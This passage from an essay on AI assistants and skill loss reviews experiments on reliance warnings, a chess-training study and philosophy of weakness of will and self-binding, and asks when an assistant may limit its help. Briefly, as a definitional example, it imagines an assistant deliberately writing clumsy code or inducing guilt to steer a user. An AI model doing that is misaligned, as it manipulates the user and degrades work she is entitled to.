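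| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by comparing the two groups that received it with the two AI groups that did not. They report odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Feedback multiplied the odds of asking for a complete answer by 0.47 and the odds of getting a test question right by 1.51. With feedback, someone who would otherwise have asked for complete answers on half of the problems would ask for them on about a third, and someone who would have got half of the test questions right would get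 about 60% right.

Most people never asked for a complete answer, so the average changes were smaller. Feedback prevented about one such request for every two people and raised the average score on a six-question test by about a third of a question.

### How sure can we be?

Before collecting data, Maier and colleagues registered predictions that feedback would reduce requests for answers and raise test scores. They then used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. If feedback had no effect, chance would produce results this favourable about three times in a hundred. The usual cutoff is five in a hundred, so they count both predictions as supported.

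One-sided tests are legitimate when researchers commit to a direction in advance, as these did. But the feedback could also have done harm, for instance by distracting people from the fractions. A two-sided test allows for that and doubles the p-values, to slightly over 0.05 for requests and 0.06 for scores, so both results narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The 95% confidence interval for requests for answers runs from 0.22 to 1.00, and the one for test scores from 0.98 to 2.33. For a person who would otherwise have got half of the test questions right, the data therefore fit anything from no improvement to a score of 70%. A simpler analysis of the group averages gives a clearer result for requests, a fall of 1 to 9 percentage points, but the interval for test scores still just includes zero. The feedback probably reduced requests for answers, but it is less certain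 that it helped people learn.

The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. People who stood to lose points used the assistant on fewer problems, but they did no better on the test than people who got feedback alone, and they reported more mental effort. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points gave people a reason to avoid the assistant without helping them judge when it was useful. An assistant that scored the analyst for writing code unaided might likewise discourage her from asking for an explanation she needed.

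Having the assistant did not significantly lower scores either. The group with AI but no feedback scored 62%, compared with 65% for the group without AI, and the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5. In Liu and colleagues' repeat experiment, most people with AI used it mainly to get answers, whereas only 39% of the group with AI but no feedback here ever asked for a complete answer. Maier and colleagues think having to ask may have made people less inclined to hand over the whole problem. The groups with feedback scored about the same as people who had worked without AI, so at best the feedback made up for what some people lost by using AI.

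The feedback seems to have done this by interrupting a habit. About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next answer too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. The researchers had not registered a prediction about this, so the result needs to be replicated, but it is encouraging for people like the analyst's colleague, who drifted into relying on AI.

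### Did the feedback inform people or steer them?

The experiment has two important limits for a soft paternalist. The feedback came after the assistant had helped, whereas a reliance check comes before. Nobody had to consider a warning to get an answer, so we can't infer from the results what would happen if the analyst read one before receiving her first program. We also can't infer how long the effect lasts, because the test immediately followed the practice.

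The other limit is that feedback did not detectably improve people's judgment of their own ability. Before the test, everyone predicted how many of the six questions they would get right. People in every group underestimated themselves, by 0.60 of a question in the feedback group and 0.53 in the group with AI alone. Feedback also made no detectable difference to how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

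One explanation is that the notes steered people without informing them. After every problem, participants saw a bar showing how much of the work the assistant had done, and they had to confirm that they had reviewed the summary. Many of them could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see. Maier and colleagues warned the model that people might use the assistant less just to oblige the researchers, which would look exactly like success. They also told the model that a note must not favour any behaviour, but in the same instructions they described bringing one's own work to the assistant for checking as "exactly the behaviour these notes exist to encourage".

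The study had no comparison group, so the researchers cannot show that people changed because of what the notes told them. If some people had read equally long notes about the history of fractions, the researchers could have seen how much of the effect came from pausing and feeling watched.

The other explanation is that people learned something the researchers didn't measure. The feedback was about whether people had just read a solution instead of working it out, while the predictions tested whether they knew how many fractions they could solve. People can learn something important about how they practise even if they still can't predict how well they would do without help.

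Both explanations fit the results. The difference matters because someone who asks for fewer answers to please a researcher has not made a better-informed choice. A true statement can influence people without manipulating them, but a soft paternalist needs it to do so by improving their understanding.

The participants also knew that a test was coming, which gave them a reason to practise that the analyst may not have. If she is about to leave programming for good and a warning makes her feel that she ought to write her own code, the warning has changed her behaviour and made her worse off by her own standards. Fewer requests for finished programs would then be a sign that the warning had failed.

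### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Far more research exists on warnings that AI may be wrong than on warnings about skill loss, but it is only indirectly relevant. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish *overreliance*, which includes accepting a wrong answer, from dependency, a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement and learning. Each can occur without the other. The analyst could lose her programming skills by using an assistant that never made a mistake. But both kinds of warning have to get the attention of someone busy with something else.

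*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a short disclaimer on AI advice. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from the AI model GPT-4o and could change their answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen advice that was often wrong. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. This group was better than people who saw no reminder at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the bean estimates.

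Such a reminder takes almost no effort to add, so even a modest benefit on one task is worth having. But each person saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last if people saw the same sentence every day. Moving or enlarging the notice may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found no significant difference between positions in a survey of 52 people, though a survey that small could easily miss one.

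People are more likely to notice warnings that are more specific. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) followed 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude for two weeks. A browser extension sent each of the chatbot's replies to a second AI model, which checked for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The extension hid the results in the first week and showed them under each reply in the second, when users could also click to see which words the model had flagged.

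Afterwards, 44 of the 45 people said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Their behaviour changed much less. In the second week, people questioned flagged replies, checked them or asked for a source 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for replies with hidden flags in the first week. Chance could easily explain the difference. People also reported seeking out other viewpoints less often in the second week.

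Part of the reason may be that people felt safer with the tool running. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and another admitted sometimes forgetting to check without it. A skill-loss warning could mislead people in the same way. If the assistant warns the analyst about losing her programming skills but not about letting it read all her contracts, she may assume that handing over the contracts won't weaken her skills.

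The study had no group that went without warnings for both weeks, so other changes in people's lives or work may have affected the results. Some of the benefit may also have appeared later. In a follow-up survey two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 said they checked replies more than they used to. Still, users' enthusiasm for a warning doesn't show that they are acting on it.

### Why people stop noticing warnings

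*Habituation* is the gradual loss of attention to something that keeps recurring. A person who moves next to a railway soon stops noticing the trains. *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing earlier research on warnings, reports that people also habituate to repeated on-screen messages, and that varying the messages' appearance slows this down. In *alert fatigue*, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue, people also learn from experience that most of the warnings are unfounded, and start ignoring the rest.

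Skill-loss warnings are especially vulnerable to alert fatigue. If an assistant warns that a figure may be wrong, the user can look it up and will sometimes find that it is. If it warns the analyst that she may be learning less, her reports still go out on time. She could read the warning twenty times a day for a year, see no sign that it was true, and still fail her programming test in the spring.

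People do respond to problems they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people produce diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more failures people saw, the less they used the tool. People get no such signal of skill loss while the assistant keeps working. The feedback in the fractions experiment may have worked better than general notices do because it showed people how little of the last problem they had done themselves, which they could recognise at once.

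Maier and colleagues also tried to prevent habituation. The model that wrote the notes could see all the earlier ones and had instructions not to repeat their points or phrasing. But each person read the notes within a single session, so their effect is very weak evidence about whether an analyst who started reading such notes in January would still be reading them in November.

Designers sometimes shorten a warning by putting the details behind a link, but few people follow it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people opened at least one of an AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 participants could open the evidence inside the same window, and they consistently called it the most useful information they had. If a fact about skill loss is material to the analyst's decision, it should be in the warning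 itself.

### Making people think first

Some designers make users think before they can see the assistant's answer, instead of relying on warnings. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. In the version Warren and colleagues describe, users have to commit to their own prediction before the AI's appears. For example, a doctor might have to enter a diagnosis before the software shows its own.

Research reviewed in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) found that this reduces overreliance on average. But it mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. In an earlier study, de Jong and colleagues found that people made the effort when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. So the design may help least when a beginner doubts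 she can solve the problem. However, the effect of the feedback on fractions did not vary detectably with people's need for cognition or confidence, although the experiment may have been too small to reveal such differences.

Bo and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the AI argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out themselves. They became better at sticking to their own answer when the advice was wrong, but they took longer and, in the jar task, were sometimes less willing to follow good advice. Maier and colleagues cite classroom research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker pupils and made them more dependent on the system. They also cite evidence that students get around such restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available.

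Nearly all of this research measures whether people make better decisions during a single session. De Jong points out that it can't show whether they keep their skills over months of use, and raises the possibility that they come to depend on the prompts. A professional who questions an AI's answers only when an on-screen prompt appears may stop questioning them when the prompts are removed.

Forcing someone to think first also puts a condition on the assistant's help, so it needs more justification than a warning does, unless the person chose the setting. A design can encourage thought without imposing such a condition. The assistant in the fractions experiment began with an explanation when people asked for general help, but gave the answer at once when they asked for it. The analyst's assistant could do the same. If she writes that her total looks wrong, it could explain where the program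 counts cancelled policies twice before offering to fix the program. If she tells it to fix the program, it should just do so.

### Do people know how much time they save?

When the analyst chooses to rely on AI, she can be wrong about what she gains as well as what she gives up. She probably expects to save time. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested whether such expectations are accurate, with 1,237 Americans and 24 short tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI. Others did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window.

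People predicted their unaided times accurately on average. With AI, they expected to finish more than a minute sooner, but the tasks took almost a minute longer than they had predicted. The AI did not save a significant amount of time overall, though it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and nothing on the easy ones. On one logic problem, people expected the AI to save them more than two minutes, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it, mainly because they had to read a long and confusing explanation.

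People who used the AI reported less mental effort, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake this ease for speed, which they call a speedup illusion. People with more AI experience were no less prone to it, and those who disliked thinking tended to expect larger time savings.

Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, in which programmers expected AI to speed them up but it slowed them down by 19%. Their work is closer to the analyst's, but they used tools from early 2025, which are now well out of date. Yu and colleagues also used an old model, and none of their tasks took more than five minutes. An assistant may well save the analyst hours on a long program. The figures are more relevant to her small requests, such as renaming a column or adding up a list, where describing the job can take as long as doing it.

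For those requests, a note about time could be more persuasive than a warning about skill. If the analyst learns that she spends four minutes explaining a change that she could make in three, she has a reason to make it herself even if she doesn't care about programming, and she also gets some practice. But the assistant would need to measure her times, and it would have to tell her just as readily when it was saving her an hour. She may also reasonably prefer to spend the extra minute to save effort, particularly at nine in the evening.

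### Which warning would be worth trying?

The evidence best supports a note that comes soon after the user has handed over some work and before she hands over more. The analyst gets her program without delay and can freely ask for another. The note comes too late to affect her first request, but even after the tenth program it can still come before many more. Raising the subject when she says "from now on" might be better still, but no experiment described here has tested a warning at that point.

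It also makes sense for the note to describe what she has done. The feedback on fractions was personal, and its results look more promising than those of general notices, though nobody has compared a personal skill-loss warning directly with a general one. Personal details also don't depend on uncertain research. The note can accurately report that the assistant wrote all eleven of her programs this month and that she changed none of them herself, even though it is still partly a guess whether relying on AI for a year will make her a worse programmer. She should be able to switch off the record-keeping that this requires.

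Maier and colleagues propose something similar for general-purpose assistants. In their example, the assistant tells a student that it has solved five similar calculus problems for her this week, so she is getting less practice at one particular step for her exam. It then offers her a few problems on that step. This is friendlier than most warnings and probably more useful, but it goes beyond what they tested, because the notes in their study could not mention an exam or suggest practising.

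The evidence on how often to show warnings is the weakest. Nine notes in one sitting seem to have helped with fractions, but that doesn't justify showing 4,400 a year. Research on habituation and alert fatigue favours showing only a few notes, varying their wording, and keeping them for skills the user is likely to care about. In the two-week study, people rated 80% of the warnings about relying on AI for health or legal questions as helpful, but only 42% of those about chatbots presenting themselves as human. For the analyst, one note after the first few weeks and another if her job changes would be a reasonable start.

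A company could test this fairly easily by asking new users which skills they want to keep, then randomly giving some a general warning, some a personal note after a month, and the rest nothing. Six months later, it could invite them all to do a short task without the assistant. It should also look at who had changed their behaviour. If the notes inform people, those who want to keep programming should ask for fewer finished programs, and those who don't should carry on much as before. If both groups cut back equally, the notes are probably steering them.

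## What if people know the cost and rely on AI anyway?

A person may understand that relying on an AI assistant could weaken a skill, want to keep the skill, and still ask the assistant to do the work, much as people who want to be fit keep skipping the gym. Another warning would tell her nothing new. Reliance checks don't account for this case because they are based on the assumption that people who understand what they may lose will either change course or accept the loss.

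### Twelve weeks with a button

The best evidence that this happens with AI comes from chess. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave chess club members twelve weeks of training on an app. Glessmer (2026) gives the number of participants as 216 in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. All had already trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

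The students played against a chess engine matched to their level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's page about the app, shows what the two randomly assigned groups saw. When a position offered an important opportunity, the app told students in both groups that there was a best move, without saying which. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and why it mattered. One group also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. This was the only difference between the groups, which had the same engine and payments.

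Students with the alerts alone improved by 64%, and students with the button by 30%. Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that the button group played better in training games, where they could use it, but substantially worse in tests without AI. By the end, the alerts-only group had caught up even in the training games. The gap remained when the researchers retested everyone some weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

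The button reduced learning most when students pressed it in positions they could have solved with effort. Pressing it for trivial problems or ones far beyond them made little difference. Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, so practising less may explain some of the gap. Even so, Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than club members who didn't join the study, though those members may have been less keen to begin with. There is no sign that the button left anyone worse at chess than when they started.

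In the first week, students pressed the button about five times a game. By week twelve they pressed it 11 times, or once every three or four moves. Yet they told the researchers that they relied on it too much and that this would hurt their learning. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. Many felt it spoiled their sense of accomplishment. When the researchers asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of the button group picked "no tips", the most common answer.

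Poulidis and his colleagues conclude that "awareness alone cannot prevent misuse". That is a fair description of these students, but the study did not test the effect of awareness. The researchers randomised only the button, and they asked about awareness after the study, when the students had twelve weeks of experience to draw on. Some may not have known about the harm to their skills in week three, and others may have given the answer they thought a researcher wanted. Nobody compared students who had received a warning with students who had not, and without any awareness of the harm, the students might have pressed the button more often.

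Being good at chess did not protect students from this loss. Those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, but still lost some. Glessmer doubts that the results apply to every kind of learning, because chess has clearly correct answers and an obvious way to win. The junior analyst's programming is fairly similar to chess, since she can see at once whether her program runs, and her assistant can nearly always give her one that does.

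### The dilemma for a soft paternalist

*Weakness of will* is knowingly acting against one's own considered judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's more exact definition: a person is weak-willed in doing one thing if she does it intentionally, believes she could do another, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. A chess student meets this definition if he presses the button on purpose, believes he could look for the move himself, and thinks it would be better, on the whole, to look.

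If his choice is voluntary, a reliance check serves no further purpose once he knows how relying on the assistant affects his skill. The assistant reveals the move, and he goes on learning less than he wants to. If his choice isn't voluntary, soft paternalism lets the assistant withhold the move from a competent, informed person who is asking for it. An assistant built on that principle would be difficult to distinguish from a hard paternalist one. Its designer could describe almost any reliance he disliked as weakness of will, since most people will admit they should practise more.

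Some philosophers would avoid the dilemma by denying that weakness of will exists. Socrates held that nobody keeps doing one thing while believing that another course is better. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century moral philosopher, argued that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something will do it if they can. On his view, the student who presses the button either can't help it or doesn't really think he should leave it alone. In the second case, when the student says "I shouldn't", he means only that other people, such as his chess coach, think he shouldn't.

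Hare's second explanation probably fits some of the students. A teenager who mainly wants to win tonight may repeat his coach's opinion without sharing it. His choice then reflects what he wants, and there is no weakness to correct. The explanation fits less well for the students who said they would rather train with no tips at all, although saying so didn't commit them to doing it.

It is less plausible that the students couldn't help pressing the button, since they left it alone on most moves even in the last week. The encyclopedia cites a story from J. L. Austin in reply to Hare. Austin imagines taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there is only one per person. He doesn't snatch them or wolf them down, and he observes that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". Pressing a button for a chess move looks much more like this than like a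 compulsion.

Feinberg takes the same view. He says that a weak-willed act, such as lighting another cigarette, often can't be explained by compulsion, passion or even an especially enticing temptation, and that "seeming fully voluntary" makes it more puzzling. Forcing the smoker to be more reasonable would infringe his autonomy.

This fits awkwardly with Feinberg's frequent explanation of a voluntary choice as one that represents the person faithfully and expresses his settled values. The student who values learning but presses the button is acting against his settled values, so by that description his choice looks less than voluntary. Arneson thinks this is an exaggeration, because a person may sometimes voluntarily act against his settled values. Arneson must be right, because otherwise nobody could voluntarily act out of character, and an observer who knew a person's values could overrule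 her whenever she departed from them.

Feinberg lists tiredness, excitement and time pressure among the factors that make a choice less voluntary. They often accompany weakness of will, but they have this effect on their own. A rested student who calmly asks for a move he knows he should look for himself has chosen voluntarily, even if asking shows weakness of will.

A designer could also argue that if the student himself thinks he should press the button less, withholding the move only holds him to his own standard, so perhaps it isn't paternalism. This is roughly what Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* calls "internal" paternalism, which corrects a person according to a standard that belongs to her own point of view. Ben-Moshe still classes it as paternalism. Arneson says a restriction isn't paternalistic if it gives effect to a person's current view of her own good, provided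 it also respects her present will about how far to pursue that good. The student at move fourteen thinks learning is good for him but doesn't want to pursue it just now, so withholding the move respects his view of his own good but overrides his present will.

Overriding an informed person sometimes seems right. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, recalls a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to burn the stump with a hot iron so that it will heal. Ahab begs him not to. He understands what will happen if they leave the wound alone, and Schelling says he is "unmistakably all there". Three sailors hold him down anyway. Schelling thinks nobody doubts they did right, and later in the film Ahab bears them no grudge.

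If the sailors were right, it was because Ahab might have died and had only a few seconds to get through before he was safe. A chess student who takes a hint tonight can still look for his own moves tomorrow. The assistant also knows much less than the sailors did. A user who writes "I know I should do this myself" may be weak-willed, may have changed her mind, or may just be making conversation about a chore she is glad to be rid of.

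It is therefore better to treat weak-willed reliance as voluntary, even though some people will lose skills they wanted to keep. INSEAD Knowledge advises organisations to resist giving learners unlimited control over when they get help. This is reasonable for a chess trainer, since people sign up for one to get better at chess. An adult who uses a general-purpose assistant at work has not signed up for training. She may want to, though, and if she does, the assistant would be allowed to limit when it helps her.

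### Tying oneself to the mast

Feinberg says it would be wrong to coerce weak-willed people uninvited, but they can ask for it in advance. His example is Odysseus, whose ship had to pass the Sirens, singers who lured sailors to their deaths. Odysseus wanted to hear them and live, so he had his crew plug their own ears, tie him to the mast, and ignore any order to untie him until they were past. When he heard the song, he demanded to be untied, and they rightly refused.

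*Self-binding* is arranging in advance to limit one's own later choices. Most of it is less dramatic, such as Schelling's example of people who put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. He would pay extra for a hotel room with the television disconnected, because he knows he will want to watch the late movie and would prefer not to watch it. He distinguishes this from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who books a skiing holiday in July is arranging something she expects to enjoy in winter, whereas Schelling asks for a room without a television to prevent himself from doing what he will want to do at eleven o'clock.

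The 40% of chess students who said they would choose no tips resemble that hotel guest. Glessmer reads their answer as a wish to be spared the temptation. But a chess club that removed the tips button because of that answer would also take it away from the other 60%. Schelling asks whether a majority may ban dessert from the dining room to discipline themselves. With software, each student can lock his own button, so nobody has to settle that question.

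*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) shows mathematically how a person could be better off without an unwanted option, even though she is free to ignore it. The paper models a junior researcher who chooses between a short project that pays off now and a long one that pays more later, and who can hand either to an AI. She builds skill only when she works alone. If resisting temptation took no effort, having the AI available could never make her worse off. The model assumes that it does take effort, which lowers her utility by α(τ − r)², where τ is the best immediate payoff she could get, r is the immediate payoff of what she actually does, and α measures how hard she finds self-control.

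Suppose success on the short project is worth 1, and her chance of success is 40% alone and 80% with the AI. If she works on the long project, she gets nothing yet, so r is 0. Without an AI, τ is 0.4 and the strain of resisting is 0.16α. With one, τ is 0.8 and the strain is 0.64α, four times as much, even if she never uses the AI. In some versions of the model, the extra strain makes her give up the long project for the short one, which she still does herself. In others, the arrival of AI leads a researcher to build skill that she would not have built otherwise.

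This is a theory, and the numbers in the example are invented, but it offers a reason why a person might sensibly ask an assistant to limit itself. If the analyst can get finished code at any moment, she has to keep deciding not to ask for it. A rule that removes the option for an evening would spare her that effort, though it may spare her very little if she can cancel it with one word.

### Midnight, with the report due at nine

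Suppose the analyst's promotion depends on a programming test. To prepare, she tells her assistant to give her hints first and not to write any code until she has tried. The assistant follows this rule for three weeks. Then, at midnight, with a report due at nine, she has a loop that won't stop. She has had two hints and understood neither, so she tells the assistant to forget the rule and just fix the loop.

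Feinberg would first ask which of the two requests is more voluntary. If someone asks a friend to wake her at 5 a.m. and ignore her protests, the friend should follow the clear-headed request, not the sleepy protests. The analyst was rested when she made her request on Sunday, but tired and short of time when she made the one on Thursday.

Even if the two requests were equally voluntary, Feinberg thinks the earlier one should prevail when the person has deliberately given up the right to take it back. He tests this on a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit a great estate and wants the peasants to have it. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. Years later, after becoming a conservative, he asks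 her to let him revoke the document.

Feinberg holds that the husband is still the same man, though some philosophers would say he is now a different person. Nobody could make a commitment, Feinberg argues, if a change of heart dissolved it. The wife's promise still binds her, and the husband can't cite his change of mind as a reason to release her, because he had asked her to guard against exactly that change. Feinberg allows that she might be right to break her word out of pity if keeping it would make her husband permanently miserable.

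The analyst never gave up the right to change her Sunday request, even if the argument so far seems to favor it. "Hints first" is a preference, and most people who set a preference in software expect to be able to unset it. If the assistant treated the request as a promise, it would hold her to something she didn't say.

The deadline is also new information. If someone had asked her on Sunday whether the rule should apply the night before a report was due, after she had already used two hints, she might well have said no. Insisting on the rule could defeat its purpose, since she is unlikely to learn much at midnight in a panic. If the AI fixes one loop, she loses a few minutes of practice, so even a tired choice is voluntary enough by Feinberg's sliding standard. A late report, however, could damage the career that the practice was meant to help.

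Schelling gives a further reason not to side automatically with the earlier self. He argues that the person who set the alarm should prevail over the person in bed, but notices that he isn't impartial, because he writes only when he is awake, "and the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". Nearly everyone who designs assistants or writes about self-control also works rested and at a desk, so the planner's point of view comes naturally to them. The analyst, too, made the rule on Sunday, before having to sit up with the loop on Thursday. Schelling adds that some people who bind themselves to a programme of exercise or piano practice would find it a bore and regret it.

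The assistant should therefore fix the loop. It can remind her of the rule in half a sentence and say it will go back to hints tomorrow. If she adds "and never give me hints again", the assistant can wait until morning to act on that, as with any standing instruction she gives when tired. If she still wants the rule gone after some sleep, the assistant should drop it.

Philosophers have puzzled over whether a rule like hers binds her. If she owes it to herself to practise, she would seem to have the power to release herself, and an obligation she can cancel at will hardly seems like an obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* says that many traditional philosophers have avoided the paradox by denying that anyone literally owes anything to herself. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, argues that releasing oneself is not incoherent. If that is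 correct, the analyst can take her rule seriously for three weeks and still be entitled to lift it on Thursday. The Russian's position was different because he had involved someone else and given up the power to cancel that person's promise.

### When she has asked the assistant not to listen

Suppose the analyst knows herself better and adds on Sunday, "If I ask for code late at night, I'll say that it's urgent. I always do. Don't give in." Thursday's deadline is the kind of situation she anticipated, so if the assistant gave in when she mentioned the report, it would be ignoring the part of her instruction meant for it.

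In psychiatry, people in a similar but much more serious position can write a *Ulysses contract*, an advance instruction about a future episode of mental illness. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might write, while she is well, that doctors should treat her if she becomes manic, even if she then refuses. She may know from experience that during an episode she feels wonderful, spends her savings and sees no reason to be in hospital.

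The case for following a patient's earlier instruction over her later refusal is strongest when illness has taken away her ability to make the decision. The analyst at midnight is tired and cross, but she can still understand her situation and decide what to do. So the comparison doesn't justify an assistant in treating her refusal as a symptom. If tiredness invalidated decisions, most people couldn't make a valid one after a long day at work.

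A careful person writing such an instruction would describe the signs of an episode in her own words, say what she wants done, and want somebody with no stake in the outcome to judge whether it is time to act on it. The analyst can likewise describe her own warning signs, such as asking for help after ten o'clock or before she has tried anything herself. Finding a disinterested judge is harder, because only the assistant is available at midnight. It can't see whether her manager is really waiting or whether her job depends on the report, while Odysseus's crew could see where the ship was.

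She might go further and tell the assistant not to give her finished code until June, whatever she says in the meantime. By Feinberg's reasoning, refusing her then would not be hard paternalism, because she asked for it voluntarily and knew what she was asking for. The objections are practical. In April her employer may double her workload, or she may leave programming and no longer want the skill. She can also use a competitor's assistant, so the refusal would delay her and probably teach her nothing. A company that offered such a strict lock would be making a commitment it might often have good reason to break.

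A delay is more sensible than a refusal. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making learners wait thirty seconds for a hint, or limiting how many they can have in a session. A company that imposed these limits on an informed adult who only wanted her code would be attaching conditions to its help for her own good, but she could choose such limits for herself. The analyst might set a ten-minute wait for finished code after ten o'clock, which would give the urge time to pass without doing any harm if the report really is due. Or she might allow herself three exceptions a month, so that Thursday uses one of them. Either would be harder to get around than the learning modes, which she can switch off at any moment. The rule should also expire after a month or two unless she renews it, so that she isn't held for long to a plan that no longer suits her.

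Nobody has shown that such rules would help. The chess students could choose whether to press the button, but nothing in the published accounts of the study suggests that they could lock it. A further trial could let one group disable the button at the start of each game until the game was over. Some of the 40% who said they wanted no tips would presumably do so. Others might put it off when they faced a difficult opponent.

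## When does a warning turn into pressure?

A user who tells her AI assistant to be strict has little reason to complain when it is. Most users never ask for this, but a designer who wants them to keep their skills may be tempted to do more than inform them. Suppose a junior analyst has told her assistant to write all her code, and the designer wants her to go back to writing some of it. He could design the assistant to give her reasons, use different default settings, make her feel guilty or refuse to help. A soft paternalist can accept some of these methods but not others.

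### Five kinds of influence

In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) defines *rational persuasion* as a deliberate attempt to change someone's mind by giving her reasons and nothing else. Galley adds that she has to change her mind because of those reasons and not, for example, to please the speaker. The assistant rationally persuades the analyst if it mentions that she will have to debug programs alone in her promotion test and she decides to practise for that reason, but not if she practises because she doesn't want to let the assistant down.

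A *nudge*, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word, uses "choice architecture" to steer people without forbidding anything or changing their economic incentives much. Choice architecture is how options are presented to a person, including their order, their wording and what happens if she does nothing. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. An assistant would be nudging the analyst if it explained its code line by line by default and let her turn this off with one setting.

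If the designer hid that setting four menus deep and made her confirm the change three times, he would have added *sludge*, Sunstein's word for making something harder than it needs to be so that fewer people do it. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to be easy to avoid, so they don't call a change a nudge if it makes a choice very difficult or costly.

Philosophers agree much less about *manipulation*. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat it as hidden influence, which works in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Online, it exploits weak points in how she makes decisions. An assistant would be manipulating the analyst in this sense if it deliberately wrote clumsy code for small jobs so that she would lose patience and do them herself.

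Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, looks instead at the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Handing a spreadsheet macro to an assistant is nothing to feel guilty about, so an assistant that tried to make the analyst feel guilty for it would be manipulating her, even if she could see exactly what it was doing.

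*Pressure* is influence that works by making refusal uncomfortable or giving it bad consequences, rather than by giving reasons. Nagging is the plainest example. It is obvious to the person being nagged, and the person nagging may say nothing false, so it fits neither account of manipulation well. Yet most people would call it manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several philosophers who therefore count pressure as a form of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

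Noggle has since proposed that pressure works through weakness of will. If so, an analyst who calmly decided that programming wasn't worth her evenings, then gave in to an assistant's repeated reminders, would be acting against her own better judgement. The designer would have caused this weakness of will in order to improve her. But giving in can also be sensible, since writing a short loop may take less effort than dismissing another reminder.

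Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Feinberg put all these methods on one scale of force, from compulsion through coercion and manipulation to simple requests. Since the methods have no sharp boundaries between them, a designer may be unable to say which word fits his warning, but he may not need to. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the particular feature people object to, then ask whether influence with that feature is a problem.

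### Can it be insulting to give someone reasons?

George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that persuasion can be objectionable even though it leaves the other person to make up her own mind. In his main example, Claire has offers from a few law schools and a few doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will think the decision through properly, and nothing she could say would change his mind about which she should choose. She has another month to decide, but this evening he presents her with income statistics, job-placement figures and testimonials about what each profession is like for women, to get her to choose law.

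Tsai thinks three things together make this paternalistic. Peter doesn't trust Claire to gather and weigh the evidence for herself, he lets her see that he doesn't, and he intrudes before she has had the chance to think it through alone. An assistant could treat the analyst much the same way. If she types one line about her code and gets six paragraphs of research on skill loss, she may reasonably conclude that somebody thinks she can't manage her own career.

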